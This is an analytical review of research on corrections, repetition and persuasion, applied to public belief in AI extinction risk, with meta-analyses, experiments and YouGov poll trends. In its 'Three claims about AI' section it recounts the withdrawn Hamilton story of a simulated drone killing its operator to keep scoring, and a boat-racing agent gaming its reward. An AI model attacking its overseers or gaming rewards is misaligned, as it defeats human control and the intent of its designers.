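The warehouse studies were small and used one story. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections do not entirely remove the effect of false information. The remaining influence was a correlation of −0.05, or an effect size of about 0.1, which is much smaller than the effect found in Michigan and only just statistically significant.

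The effect varies around this average in ways that matter for news stories. According to Walter and Tukachinsky, corrections work less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had met it several times before the correction, or when the correction came late. They work better when they are coherent, fit the audience's worldview, and come from whoever made the original claim. The finding about repetition links the continued influence of corrected claims to the illusory truth effect, since familiar claims are also harder to correct.

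Invented stories are easier to correct than real ones. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018), an earlier meta-analysis of 65 attempts at correction, found that receiving a correction correlated at 0.48 with believing less in misinformation that researchers had made up, but at only 0.14 for real-world misinformation. As effect sizes, these are about 1.1 and 0.3. Participants have no prior opinions about a fictional warehouse, but many people have opinions about AI before they read a correction.

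Chan and Albarracin (2023) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They pooled 205 effect sizes from 60,861 participants and concluded that attempts to debunk misinformation about science were, on average, unsuccessful. The average effect was 0.19, and its confidence interval included zero. After they corrected coding mistakes, the data set grew to 245 effect sizes and the average fell to 0.11, still not significantly different from zero.

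In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected that Chan and Albarracin's average combined two different quantities. Suppose people who have never heard a false claim would rate its truth at 30 out of 100, people who have heard it rate it at 70, and people who have also read a correction rate it at 50. The correction has lowered belief by 20 points, and 20 points of the claim's influence persist. Chan and Albarracin counted the improvement as positive and the persistence as negative, so the average in this example is zero, even though the correction removed half of the claim's influence.

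Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Nobody would average the pounds lost with the pounds not lost and conclude that the diet had failed. Simmons analysed the two effects separately and found an average correction effect of 0.48 and an average persistence effect of −0.39. Together, those figures would mean that corrections removed a little over half of the influence, but they come largely from different experiments, and Simmons warns against citing either average because the studies differ so much.

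In their reply, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended the combined measure. Only 28% of the experiments provided both quantities, so combining them allowed the use of far more data. They also found signs of opposite publication biases. Studies of correction seemed to go unpublished when the correction failed, and studies of persistence when little of the false belief persisted. Averaging the two sets partly cancels these biases. They reported a separate correction effect of 0.39 (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50) and wrote that they had never suggested corrections had no effect.

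The two sides therefore agree that corrections help and that some influence usually remains. They disagree about the headline, which calls corrections "unsuccessful", and the critics have the better case. A score of zero on the combined measure means that a correction removed about half of the claim's influence, which few readers would guess from that word. Butler and colleagues counted 18 of 52 later papers (35%) that cited the result as evidence that corrections have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracin checked the same papers and counted six, so on either count some papers overstated the result.

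### Whether corrections backfire

For some years, many people feared that corrections could strengthen the false beliefs they were meant to correct. *Nudges in a post-truth world* describes the best-known evidence, an experiment by Nyhan and Reifler. Participants read mock news articles containing a real quotation from President Bush implying that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Some also read a correction based on the official Duelfer Report, which had found no such weapons. Conservatives who read the correction believed more strongly that Iraq had possessed the weapons than conservatives who did not read it.

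Nyhan and Reifler found that result in 2005 but not in 2006, when the correction made conservatives' beliefs more accurate. *Processing political misinformation* (2017), which recounts this history, also reports two new experiments on political claims. In both, people believed the false claims less after the correction. Swire-Thompson and colleagues have suggested that some apparent backfires were measurement errors, since most studies that reported one had measured belief with a single question. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* summarises their argument and adds that participants may respond to what they think the researchers expect.

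Corrections might also backfire in a different way, through the illusory truth effect. Correcting a claim usually means repeating it, and the repetition might increase belief in it more than the correction reduces it, especially among people who had never heard the claim. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020) tested this in three experiments. The first gave weak evidence of a backfire, which disappeared in an exact replication with more participants. In the third, people read corrections of claims that were new to them while doing a distracting task, and the researchers tested them a week later. These conditions should have made a backfire likely, but the results were substantial evidence against one.

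Readers of an article that debunks a story about AI may still believe the story more than they should, though probably not more than if they had never read the article.

Research on repetition gives some idea of which corrections work best. Ye and colleagues compared studies in which people received some sign during the exposure phase that a statement was false with studies in which they received none. The average effect of repetition was 0.43 without a sign and −0.18 with one, so people who received a sign rated repeated statements as slightly less true than new ones.

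The kind of sign seemed to matter a great deal:

| Sign that a statement was false | Effect size | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after a delay | −1.12 | 7 |
| Immediate feedback | −0.91 | 2 |
| Unreliable source | −0.73 | 16 |
| Qualifier such as "it is unlikely that" | −0.57 | 7 |
| Plain label | 0.04 | 5 |

Delayed feedback, such as telling people at the end of the exposure phase which statements had been false, reversed the truth effect. Plain labels had almost no effect. The figures for these methods seem to measure the change from giving no indication of whether a statement is true, since their average is close to the overall change of −0.66 that Ye and colleagues report after adjusting for other features of the studies. Ye and colleagues urge caution because each figure is based on so few estimates. The wording of a label may also matter. They mention research in which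 marking a statement as disputed by fact-checkers had little effect, while marking it as false eliminated the truth effect.

Feedback can reverse the effect of repetition, while a correction barely weakened the warehouse story, because participants in the two kinds of study were asked different questions. In research on the truth effect, people are asked whether the statement is true, and those who remember the feedback can say no. The warehouse questions were about explosions and insurance, so nothing prompted students to check whether the paint was real. In Johnson and Seifert's first experiment in 1993, only 13% of students blamed the paint and gas when asked directly what was responsible for the fire, yet about 65% mentioned them somewhere as if nothing had contradicted the report. (Both figures include students who never read a correction.) Polling people on whether a discredited story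 is true could therefore miss much of its influence.

### Three claims about AI

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator could forbid an attack. Hamilton said the drone killed the operator because the operator was keeping it from earning points. Its trainers then taught it not to do that, so it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

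The society published the story in its conference report, and news outlets around the world repeated it at the start of June. The Air Force denied having run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken. He said the drone came from a thought experiment from outside the military, which the Air Force had never run. He added that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

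Nobody appears to have measured how much the story still influences people who know that Hamilton withdrew it. The conditions that Walter and Tukachinsky identify mostly favour lasting influence. The speaker was an obvious authority, the story spread widely before he withdrew it, and the correction came more than a week after the talk. But Hamilton made the correction himself, which works against lasting influence. "He misspoke" explains the error, but explaining the error did not help in Connor Desai and Reimers' experiment. The correction also doesn't offer another account of how an AI system might come to harm the people in charge of it, so readers who had no other account probably still picture the drone.

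The withdrawal also turned the story from a report of a simulation into a thought experiment, which is an argument and only as good as its reasoning. Real cases give that reasoning some support. In 2016 OpenAI described an AI agent that it had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it outscored human players without finishing the race. This shows that a system can pursue points in a way its designers did not want, but not that it would attack a person to get them.

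The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI has a sounder basis, but people have often overstated it. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit, made the claim famous with a slide in a March 2023 talk. The figure came from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, to which 738 machine learning researchers responded. Only 162 of them answered the question the slide was based on, so "half of AI researchers" meant about 81 people.

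AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely it was that humans' inability to control future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Someone who expected AI to take power but leave everyone alive could therefore give a high figure. The median answer was 10%. Other respondents, chosen at random, were asked about the same outcome from future AI advances of any kind, and their median was 5%. Logically, the second figure should have been at least as high as the first, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to that outcome. Chance may have produced the difference, or the mention of a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. A speaker who picked the second question would have reported 5% instead of 10%.

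But the figure still had some value, because a much larger survey by Grace and colleagues in 2023 asked both questions again and got the same two medians. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of the researchers who replied saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparably bad. This corrected claim is harder to quote than the original but almost as worrying.

Reassuring claims can be overstated in the same way. AI safety researchers often describe AI models as black boxes, because nobody can fully trace how a model arrives at its answers. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, told a House of Lords inquiry that recent advances had "resolved this issue". The claim was wrong, because researchers could explain in detail how some small models did certain simple tasks but could not do the same for the large models the inquiry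 was about.

The claim that engineers can look inside a model and see what it is doing could also easily outlast its correction. It gives people a reason to feel safe, and the correction removes that reason without replacing it. Someone who accepts the correction might still assume, when they read about a model misbehaving, that its makers must have been able to predict it.

### A false example and a false thesis

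Each of these claims supported a broader thesis. The drone illustrated the idea that AI systems may turn against human control, and the claim about black boxes backed the idea that people can keep AI safe. When an example fails, the thesis loses only the support that example gave it, just as when a warning turns out to be a copy. A person who first took the possibility of rogue AI seriously because of Hamilton's drone should return to their earlier opinion, then consider the boat race and the break-ins of 2026 on their merits.

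Failed examples can count against a thesis if there are enough of them. If AI systems often resisted human control, people who searched hard for cases should find some real ones. If every case reported since 2023 had turned out to be a misunderstanding, that would have been evidence that such behaviour is rare. One retraction is very weak evidence of that, particularly when other reports have held up. It is stronger evidence about the reliability of the speaker, whose next story deserves more checking.

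To refute the thesis itself, someone would have to show that its general reasoning fails, for instance that systems trained to score points have no tendency to get around the people who limit their scores. Nobody has shown that, or that such systems will get around those people whenever they can.

The continued influence effect concerns claims that have been corrected, which limits what it can explain about belief in extinction risk. In the laboratory, everyone can agree that the closet was empty, so any further use of the paint and gas looks like an error. No investigator can announce that the extinction claim was a mistake. People who still believe it after hearing Yann LeCun call the risk close to zero, or still dismiss it after hearing Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, have heard one side of a dispute rather than a correction. The effect could apply to someone who has learned that the drone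 story is false but still worries because of it, or to someone who has learned that engineers can't read a model's reasoning but still feels calm because of that belief.

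## What shifts people's estimates of AI catastrophe

Several groups have tried to change people's views on AI risk and measured the result. These experiments are the most direct evidence of how people form opinions about the extinction claim, but most are small, and several come from people who want the public to worry more.

### Written arguments

AI Impacts, the group behind the 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, tested short written arguments on about 570 Americans in four rounds. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity "go extinct or be substantially disempowered", read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated again. In the main round, which had 500 participants, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average estimate was 24%, and the average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

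One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts presented it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it was only an argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Two of the genuine arguments did worse than the decoy at raising estimates, and people rated the decoy the third most compelling. These rankings are mostly noise, since only about 45 people read each argument. Still, the decoy illustrates that some people change their answer simply because someone asks twice. Participants who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often than others, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot again, and those who chose from ranges gave lower initial estimates.

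In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people in that round, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. If the 28 who moved had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 80 tries. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on balance. This is some evidence that people respond to reasons, because both versions repeated the extinction claim and repetition alone should have raised estimates in both. But the counterarguments also exposed readers to claims dismissing the risk, so repetition could have lowered estimates too, and AI Impacts compared different rounds rather than randomly assigned groups.

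The argument from expert opinion did worst. It implied that experts put the probability at around 5%, and the median participant said 11%, so many readers had good reason to lower their estimates. Expert testimony did better in Wilson's pilot study in *Effective AI Outreach*, perhaps because readers there rated their concern rather than estimating a probability. 100 people each read one of four texts, and 79% said it had made them more concerned. The text about experts' worries did about as well as the three that gave arguments or told a story, although people finished it much faster.

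That 79% is weak evidence. Wilson did not measure anyone's concern beforehand and had no comparison group that read something else. He asked participants whether the reading had affected their concern, and three of the five answers were degrees of "more concerned". Twenty of the participants were his friends or family.

### Articles, videos and headlines

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce threats to human survival, tested news articles and videos on 500 American and Dutch adults in ten surveys of 50. Before and after reading or watching one item, participants ranked events that might cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would. Depending on the item, 26% to 64% of participants ranked AI higher afterwards or named it for the first time. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

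Salience probably explains much of the change in the rankings. Someone who has just watched a video about AI destroying humanity will think of AI when asked to name threats, whether or not the video convinced them. The Observatory also counted only increases as effects and treated decreases as no change, so random changes of mind could only add to the total. The average estimate doesn't have that problem, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much of the rise came from asking participants twice or from their guessing what the researchers hoped to see.

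In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans. Average estimates rose by 4 to 11 points, with the largest rise following a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The results only partly support the Observatory's suggestion that items from trusted outlets had more effect. Fox News was trusted by the fewest readers, and its video did least to move AI up the rankings. But the video raised estimates by about 8 points, as much as an article in *The Economist*, while a second *Time* article raised them by only 4. The items also contained different arguments, whose effects could easily be mistaken for effects of trust.

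Two larger studies compared randomly assigned groups. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna gave 1,200 Americans either no article or one of three about catastrophic AI risk: a frightening one, a hopeful one, or a mixture. Participants rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The frightening article raised ratings most, even though readers found it less credible than the others. Its readers were a third as likely as the control group to choose 1, and 9% of them chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group.

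These results are weak evidence that fear persuades people when reasons don't. The hopeful article described promising work on reducing the risk, which is itself a reason to think the risk is lower. There was also only one article for each tone, and Johanna warns that she tested many things without firm hypotheses.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report the largest experiments on AI risk messages. They ran three, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and published their plans in advance. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, about either extinction, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in content but not in style.

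Extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

Of all the studies of AI risk, these come closest to testing repeated exposure, because a reader of five headlines sees the claim several times with little argument. The effect was about 6% or 7% of the length of the scale, roughly twice the effect of seeing a trivia statement once before. But a warning in the style of a respected newspaper also carries authority. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines also raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms by 0.18 points, so they may have worked partly by making AI seem more powerful in general.

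Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. They found no consistent sign of this. One experiment suggested that extinction headlines made present harms seem less serious, but the next, larger experiment did not replicate the result, and people in every group thought present harms more likely than catastrophe. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes this as evidence against distraction in individual readers, but points out that the findings leave open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

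### A talk and a debate

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, spoke for about 13 minutes at the Harvard talk in March 2026. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, about 180 people attended and 89 completed surveys both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median's jump from 50% to 70% exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven wide ranges and the median moved up by one.

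The change depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Heard or read before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Both repetition and argument would produce this pattern, because the first few encounters with a claim increase belief the most, and people who already know an argument have no reason to change their minds when they hear it again. The fall among experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance.

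The audience's estimates before the talk are more informative. If years of exposure had raised belief, people who had heard a lot about the risk should have arrived with higher estimates than people who had heard little, but their estimates were not significantly higher. This is only weak evidence against a simple repetition account, because everyone had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and newcomers who do that may already be unusually worried. Among the AI experts Field surveyed, greater familiarity did go with greater concern, but neither survey can distinguish people who had often heard the claim from people who had studied the reasons for it.

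The Harvard result has other weaknesses besides the self-selected audience and the lack of a control group. Soares and Kestin wrote the paper about their own event. People who answer the same question an hour apart, before and after a persuasive talk, may feel they should change their answer, even if the survey is anonymous. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, which probably raised their estimates both times.

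Audiences seem to change their minds less when the other side gets equal time. In June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debated Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on whether AI research poses an existential threat. Beforehand, 67% of the audience thought it did, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. The organiser, Munk Debates (2023), reports that 92% said they might change their minds, but only 3% did. The small shift favoured the sceptics. If 3% is the net difference between the two votes, more people may have switched, since switches in opposite directions cancel out.

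### Persuasion on other subjects

Experiments on other subjects are much larger and help show why a message works. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. For a randomly chosen group, the chatbot argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever this fit naturally into the conversation. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point in a vote on the policy. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

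The open chatbot was far more persuasive than the covert one, but this doesn't separate the effect of argument from that of repetition, because the covert chatbot also gave arguments and didn't repeat them much. Four in ten users never encountered one. Users it steered towards basic income had an average of three conversations containing such arguments, and those it steered away had fewer than two. A typical covert conversation had 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open one.

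Timing also favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured opinion straight afterwards, when many of the covert mentions were days or weeks old. Among people whose last opening for a covert mention came within 24 hours of the survey, the estimated effect was 0.10 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure. (Those people differed from the rest in how they used the chatbot, so that comparison isn't a clean one.)

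The experiment is better evidence on whether passing mentions have a cumulative effect. Velez and colleagues divided users into thirds by how many openings for persuasion their earlier conversations would have offered. The top third had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions shifted no further. If mentions of AI extinction work the same way, coming across a few more in passing won't make a person noticeably more worried. The comparison is limited because the experiment was about basic income, which frightens few people, and even the top third averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations.

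Open conversations can be far more persuasive, and the amount of information in them seems to matter. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than ordinary people, professional canvassers and champion debaters in text conversations about British policy. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable factual claims per conversation explained 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. When the AI had to write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the debaters disappeared.

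Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people hardly noticed when a partner gave them false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why the number of claims matters. People may weigh each claim, or they may take a long list as a sign that the case is strong. In the second case, an argument would change minds partly through quantity, much as repetition does, even though the listener had heard reasons and could recite some of them.

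*Just the Facts* (2026) tested which parts of AI dialogues reduce belief in conspiracy theories by removing one part at a time. Removing the facts weakened the effect, and no other change made a credible difference. Telling the AI to be brief halved the length of its replies and cut the number of claims by a third without detectably weakening the effect. Nobody appears to have run this kind of test on a message about AI risk.

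The effects of argument also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' 12.9-point effect on agreement had shrunk to 1.9 points. Human persuaders had moved agreement by 7.3 points, and the remaining 0.4 points were indistinguishable from zero. The AI Impacts, Observatory and Harvard studies all measured opinion at the end of a single session, so a rise of six or seven points in them may be weak evidence of what people believed the following year.

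### Repeating weak arguments

People often meet the same argument many times, so repetition and argument can also work together. *The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement With Weak and Strong Arguments* (Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques, 2009) tested whether repeating an argument increases agreement only if the argument is strong. In the first experiment, 39 students in Santa Barbara read arguments for a comprehensive exam, an unpopular idea. Some believed that their own university was considering the exam, and others that a distant university was. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with arguments they had just read and with new ones.

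Students with nothing at stake agreed more with repeated arguments than with new ones (4.57 against 3.78), whether the arguments were weak or strong. Students who thought they might have to take an exam agreed more with strong arguments when they had seen them before (5.17 against 4.32), but not with weak ones (3.20 against 3.34). A second experiment, with 52 students, found a similar pattern. In a third, 83 students judged the same arguments twice, a minute apart. The second time, those with nothing at stake gave favourable judgements to 28% of the arguments they had initially rejected, compared with 17% for those who might have to take the exam.

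Moons and colleagues explain this with two formulas. Let C be the probability that a reader's answer follows the quality of the argument, and F the probability that familiarity or some other automatic influence makes them agree when it doesn't. The chance of agreeing is then:

- with a strong argument: C + (1 − C) × F
- with a weak argument: (1 − C) × F

In the second experiment, having something at stake raised C from 0.16 to 0.32, and repetition raised F from 0.56 to 0.67. These values imply that repetition would raise agreement with weak arguments from 47% to 56% among students with nothing at stake, and from 38% to 46% among students who might face the exam.

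The formulas therefore imply that careful readers are still open to a repeated weak argument, only slightly less than careless ones. They also imply that repetition helps weak and strong arguments equally, which is not what the ratings suggested. Among careful readers, the difference in how much repetition helped weak and strong arguments narrowly missed statistical significance in the second experiment. It is safer to conclude that caring about a subject makes people better at rejecting weak arguments, and may or may not stop repetition from helping those arguments.

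In an earlier study, Claypool, Mackie, Garcia-Marques, McIntosh and Udall found that repeating a message made people more sensitive to the quality of its arguments if the subject affected them, and less sensitive if it did not. People who regard AI extinction as science fiction see little personal stake in it, so repetition might help a poor argument as much as a good one. People who fear for their children might examine the argument more closely each time they hear it. The same would apply to arguments that AI is harmless.

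Adding weak arguments to a strong one has less predictable results. In one experiment in *The paradox of argument strength*, people who read a strong argument for a railway project rated the project 3.75 on average, while those who also read three weak arguments rated it 3.47. In another, on a different topic, the weak arguments increased the persuasive effect. A long list of reasons to fear AI, or to ignore it, might therefore persuade less than the best reason alone.

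### An experiment that would separate the causes

The experiments on AI risk can't show how much of a change in people's estimates came from repetition, because none of them varied how many times people encountered the extinction claim while keeping the reasons for it the same. Articles and talks repeat the claim while also arguing for it, usually in the words of someone with authority.

Most of these studies were also poorly suited to detecting an effect of repetition. AI Impacts, the Observatory and the Harvard survey all asked people for an estimate first. With trivia, judging whether a claim is true when first seeing it suppresses the effect of repetition, and giving an initial estimate probably did the same here. The second estimate came too soon for that protection to wear off. The rises in these studies are therefore more likely to reflect argument, trust or a wish to please than repetition,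 but the studies don't show how repetition affects people who haven't been asked for an estimate.

A better experiment would vary the causes separately. Participants could receive short texts on their phones over two weeks, as in the study of corporate wrongdoing by Pillai and colleagues. Some texts would only assert that AI could end humanity, and others would add a reason, such as the argument that an AI system would resist being switched off. All would be equally long and name equally qualified speakers, and nobody would give an estimate beforehand. Random assignment would then allow these comparisons:

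| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| One assertion, or a text about AI that doesn't mention extinction | A single exposure |
| The same assertion eight times from one expert, or once | Repetition |
| The assertion from eight experts, or eight times from one | Additional voices |
| One argument, or one assertion | Reasons |
| The same argument eight times, or once | Repetition of reasons |

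The last comparison needs care, because someone who rereads an argument may understand it better. The researchers could check for this by asking people to explain the argument in their own words. They could also give half of each group a good rebuttal. It should have less effect on people who had only grown used to the claim, because they never relied on the reason it rebuts.

One group of participants should answer the next day and a different group a month later, because answering exposes people to the claim again and makes them think about whether it is true. To distinguish a change in belief from a readiness to agree with a familiar sentence, the researchers should ask everyone to rate the truth of the claim, give a probability, and say whether engineers could always shut down a misbehaving AI system. Other groups should receive the statement that AI poses no threat to human survival,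 some with reasons and some without.

Such an experiment would need thousands of people. By a common rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect requires 16 divided by the square of the effect size in each group. One earlier encounter with a piece of trivia shifts opinion on a single statement by about an eighth of a standard deviation, which would take about 1,000 people per group to detect. If half the effect has faded by the delayed test, it would take about 4,000.

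Repetition alone would be much cheaper to test because it takes far fewer people. In the climate study by Jiang and colleagues, each person served as their own comparison by rating both claims they had seen before and claims they had not. The effect of repetition was about the same size for the scientists' claims, the sceptics' claims and neutral claims about the weather. A first test on AI would need only a few hundred participants and a few dozen bare assertions, some alarming and some reassuring. The same design could not measure the effect of argument, because a good reason for believing one claim about AI often makes the others more believable too.

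## Whether the rise in concern since 2023 fits repetition

Until someone runs that experiment, trends in public opinion offer a rougher test. Americans have had more than three years to hear the extinction claim repeatedly, and their concern should have changed differently over that time if repetition drove it than if evidence did.

Checking this requires a poll question asked repeatedly in the same words. Our World in Data points out that such data are rare for AI because most surveys are run only once. The most useful series comes from the polling firm YouGov, which since April 2023 has asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

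### Seven readings of one question

The April 2023 figures come from YouGov's account of two polls that month, and the November figure comes from YouGov (2023). Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the late 2024 figure. The last three figures come from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), YouGov (2025) and YouGov's *AI* (2026).

| Interviews | People | Very or somewhat concerned | Very concerned |
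|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | 19% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% | 18% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | 18% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% | 14% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | 16% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% | 18% |

The question's wording hardly changed, but the questions around it did. In the first poll, it followed a question that mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". After some criticism, YouGov ran the second poll without that lead-in. It also asked about eight other possible causes of extinction, and first let people say that AI ending humanity was impossible, which 10% did. Concern again came to 46%, so the lead-in had probably not inflated the first result by much, although the effects of the various changes could have cancelled out.

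In YouGov's questionnaires for March 2025 and spring 2026, the extinction question comes last, after a list of other harms such as deepfakes and job losses. In the 2026 version, it comes straight after a question about whether to trust generals or AI systems with deadly force, which may have made some respondents gloomier.

Samples of about 1,100 have a margin of error of about 4 points, so the difference between two of them has a margin of nearly 6. The rise from 37% to 43% in the spring of 2025 barely exceeds that margin, and the rise from 43% to 45% could be due to chance. The fall from 46% to 36% is too large to be chance.

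### What each explanation predicts

If the effect of repetition accumulates, concern should rise steadily and then flatten, because the first few encounters with a claim add the most. If people respond to events, concern should jump after an event and stay near its new level unless later news undercuts it. If people follow party cues, adopting the positions of politicians they support, concern should diverge between the parties' supporters, and the overall level might barely change.

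The overall figures fit none of these well. Concern fell by 10 points and then rose again, returning by April 2026 to about its level three years earlier. A simple repetition account doesn't easily explain this, because the number of times a person has heard the claim can't go down.

A defender of that account can reply that the effect of repetition fades. In the month-long trivia experiment by Henderson and colleagues, only about a fifth of the effect remained at the end. Concern might then follow recent coverage rather than total exposure. The April 2023 polls came within weeks of an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, when the subject was getting heavy news coverage. If coverage of extinction fell in 2024 and rose again in 2025, the fading effect of repetition would produce the dip in concern.

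Someone could test whether the rise in concern since 2023 fits repetition by comparing polls with a monthly count of news stories that mention AI and human extinction. But even a close match would not show whether repetition or a sensible response to events caused the rise, since events also cause coverage.

The fall has other possible explanations. People may have got used to the idea, just as the participants who received repeated texts about corporate wrongdoing came to mind the wrongdoing slightly less. They may have heard more often that the risk was hype. Or they may have spent 2024 using chatbots that did nothing alarming, and reasonably taken that as weak evidence against the risk.

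Worry about extinction dipped in 2024, but general worry about AI did not. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. This could be a response to ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022, or an effect of repetition that levelled off very quickly. Annual polls are too far apart to tell which.

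### Who moved

Although the total in YouGov's series stayed flat, concern fell sharply among young adults and rose among older ones. In the second April 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. By spring 2026 the gap had closed, with figures of 43% and 44%. Each age group contains at most a few hundred people, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

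Repetition would explain the rise in concern among older people. They used AI least and had probably heard least about it, so each new encounter should have affected them more. Repetition does not explain why young people became less concerned about extinction, even as they grew more wary of AI in general. In McClain and Park's figures, the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, and 73% of under-30s now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Some may have replaced a worry about extinction with one about finding work.

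In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so the frequent users weren't simply more anxious people. In late 2024, according to Nanji, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall.

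Exposure could explain both gaps, because people who use AI or read about it are likely to come across the extinction claim more often. But they are also more likely to know the arguments, and users have seen firsthand what the systems can do. Age probably also accounts for some of the 2023 gap between users and non-users. In March 2025, 18% of adults under 30 had never used AI tools, compared with 43% of those aged 65 and over.

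Growth in the number of users can't account for much of the later rise. Between March 2025 and spring 2026, the share of Americans who used AI at least weekly went from 28% to 37%. Even if all of those new users had never used AI before, and starting to use it raised their concern by the full 26-point gap seen in 2023, that would explain only about 2 points of the 8-point rise in national concern.

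### How large a shift repetition could produce

Comparing polls with experiments requires converting percentages into standard deviations. Suppose concern follows a bell curve across the public, and people call themselves concerned once they pass a fixed point on it. That point was 0.36 standard deviations above the average in late 2024, when 36% were concerned, and 0.18 above it in June 2025, when 43% were. The average therefore rose by about 0.18 standard deviations.

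Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.17 for repeated headlines. The match is mostly a coincidence of units, because opinions on a single statement, which polls measure, vary about three times as much as the average ratings behind most laboratory effect sizes. The conversion used earlier for trivia turns an effect of 0.17 into about 0.06 standard deviations in a poll, enough to raise concern from 36% to about 38%.

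The polls are also imprecise. Each has a margin of error of 4 points, so the true shift could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.33 standard deviations. Measuring the rise from the lowest reading in the series makes it look larger too, because a low reading is often partly due to chance.

Repetition should have less effect on people who have already heard a claim. On Hassan and Barber's logarithmic curve, each doubling of encounters raises belief by the same amount, so an eleventh encounter adds only about a seventh of that amount. Many Americans had met the extinction claim by 2023, in films if not in the news, so most of them would need many more encounters for their belief to rise noticeably.

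It is possible to work out roughly how many:

| Rise | Shift in standard deviations | Growth in total encounters needed, if the claim works like trivia | If it works like a headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults, 36% to 43% | 0.18 | about 3 times | about 10 times |
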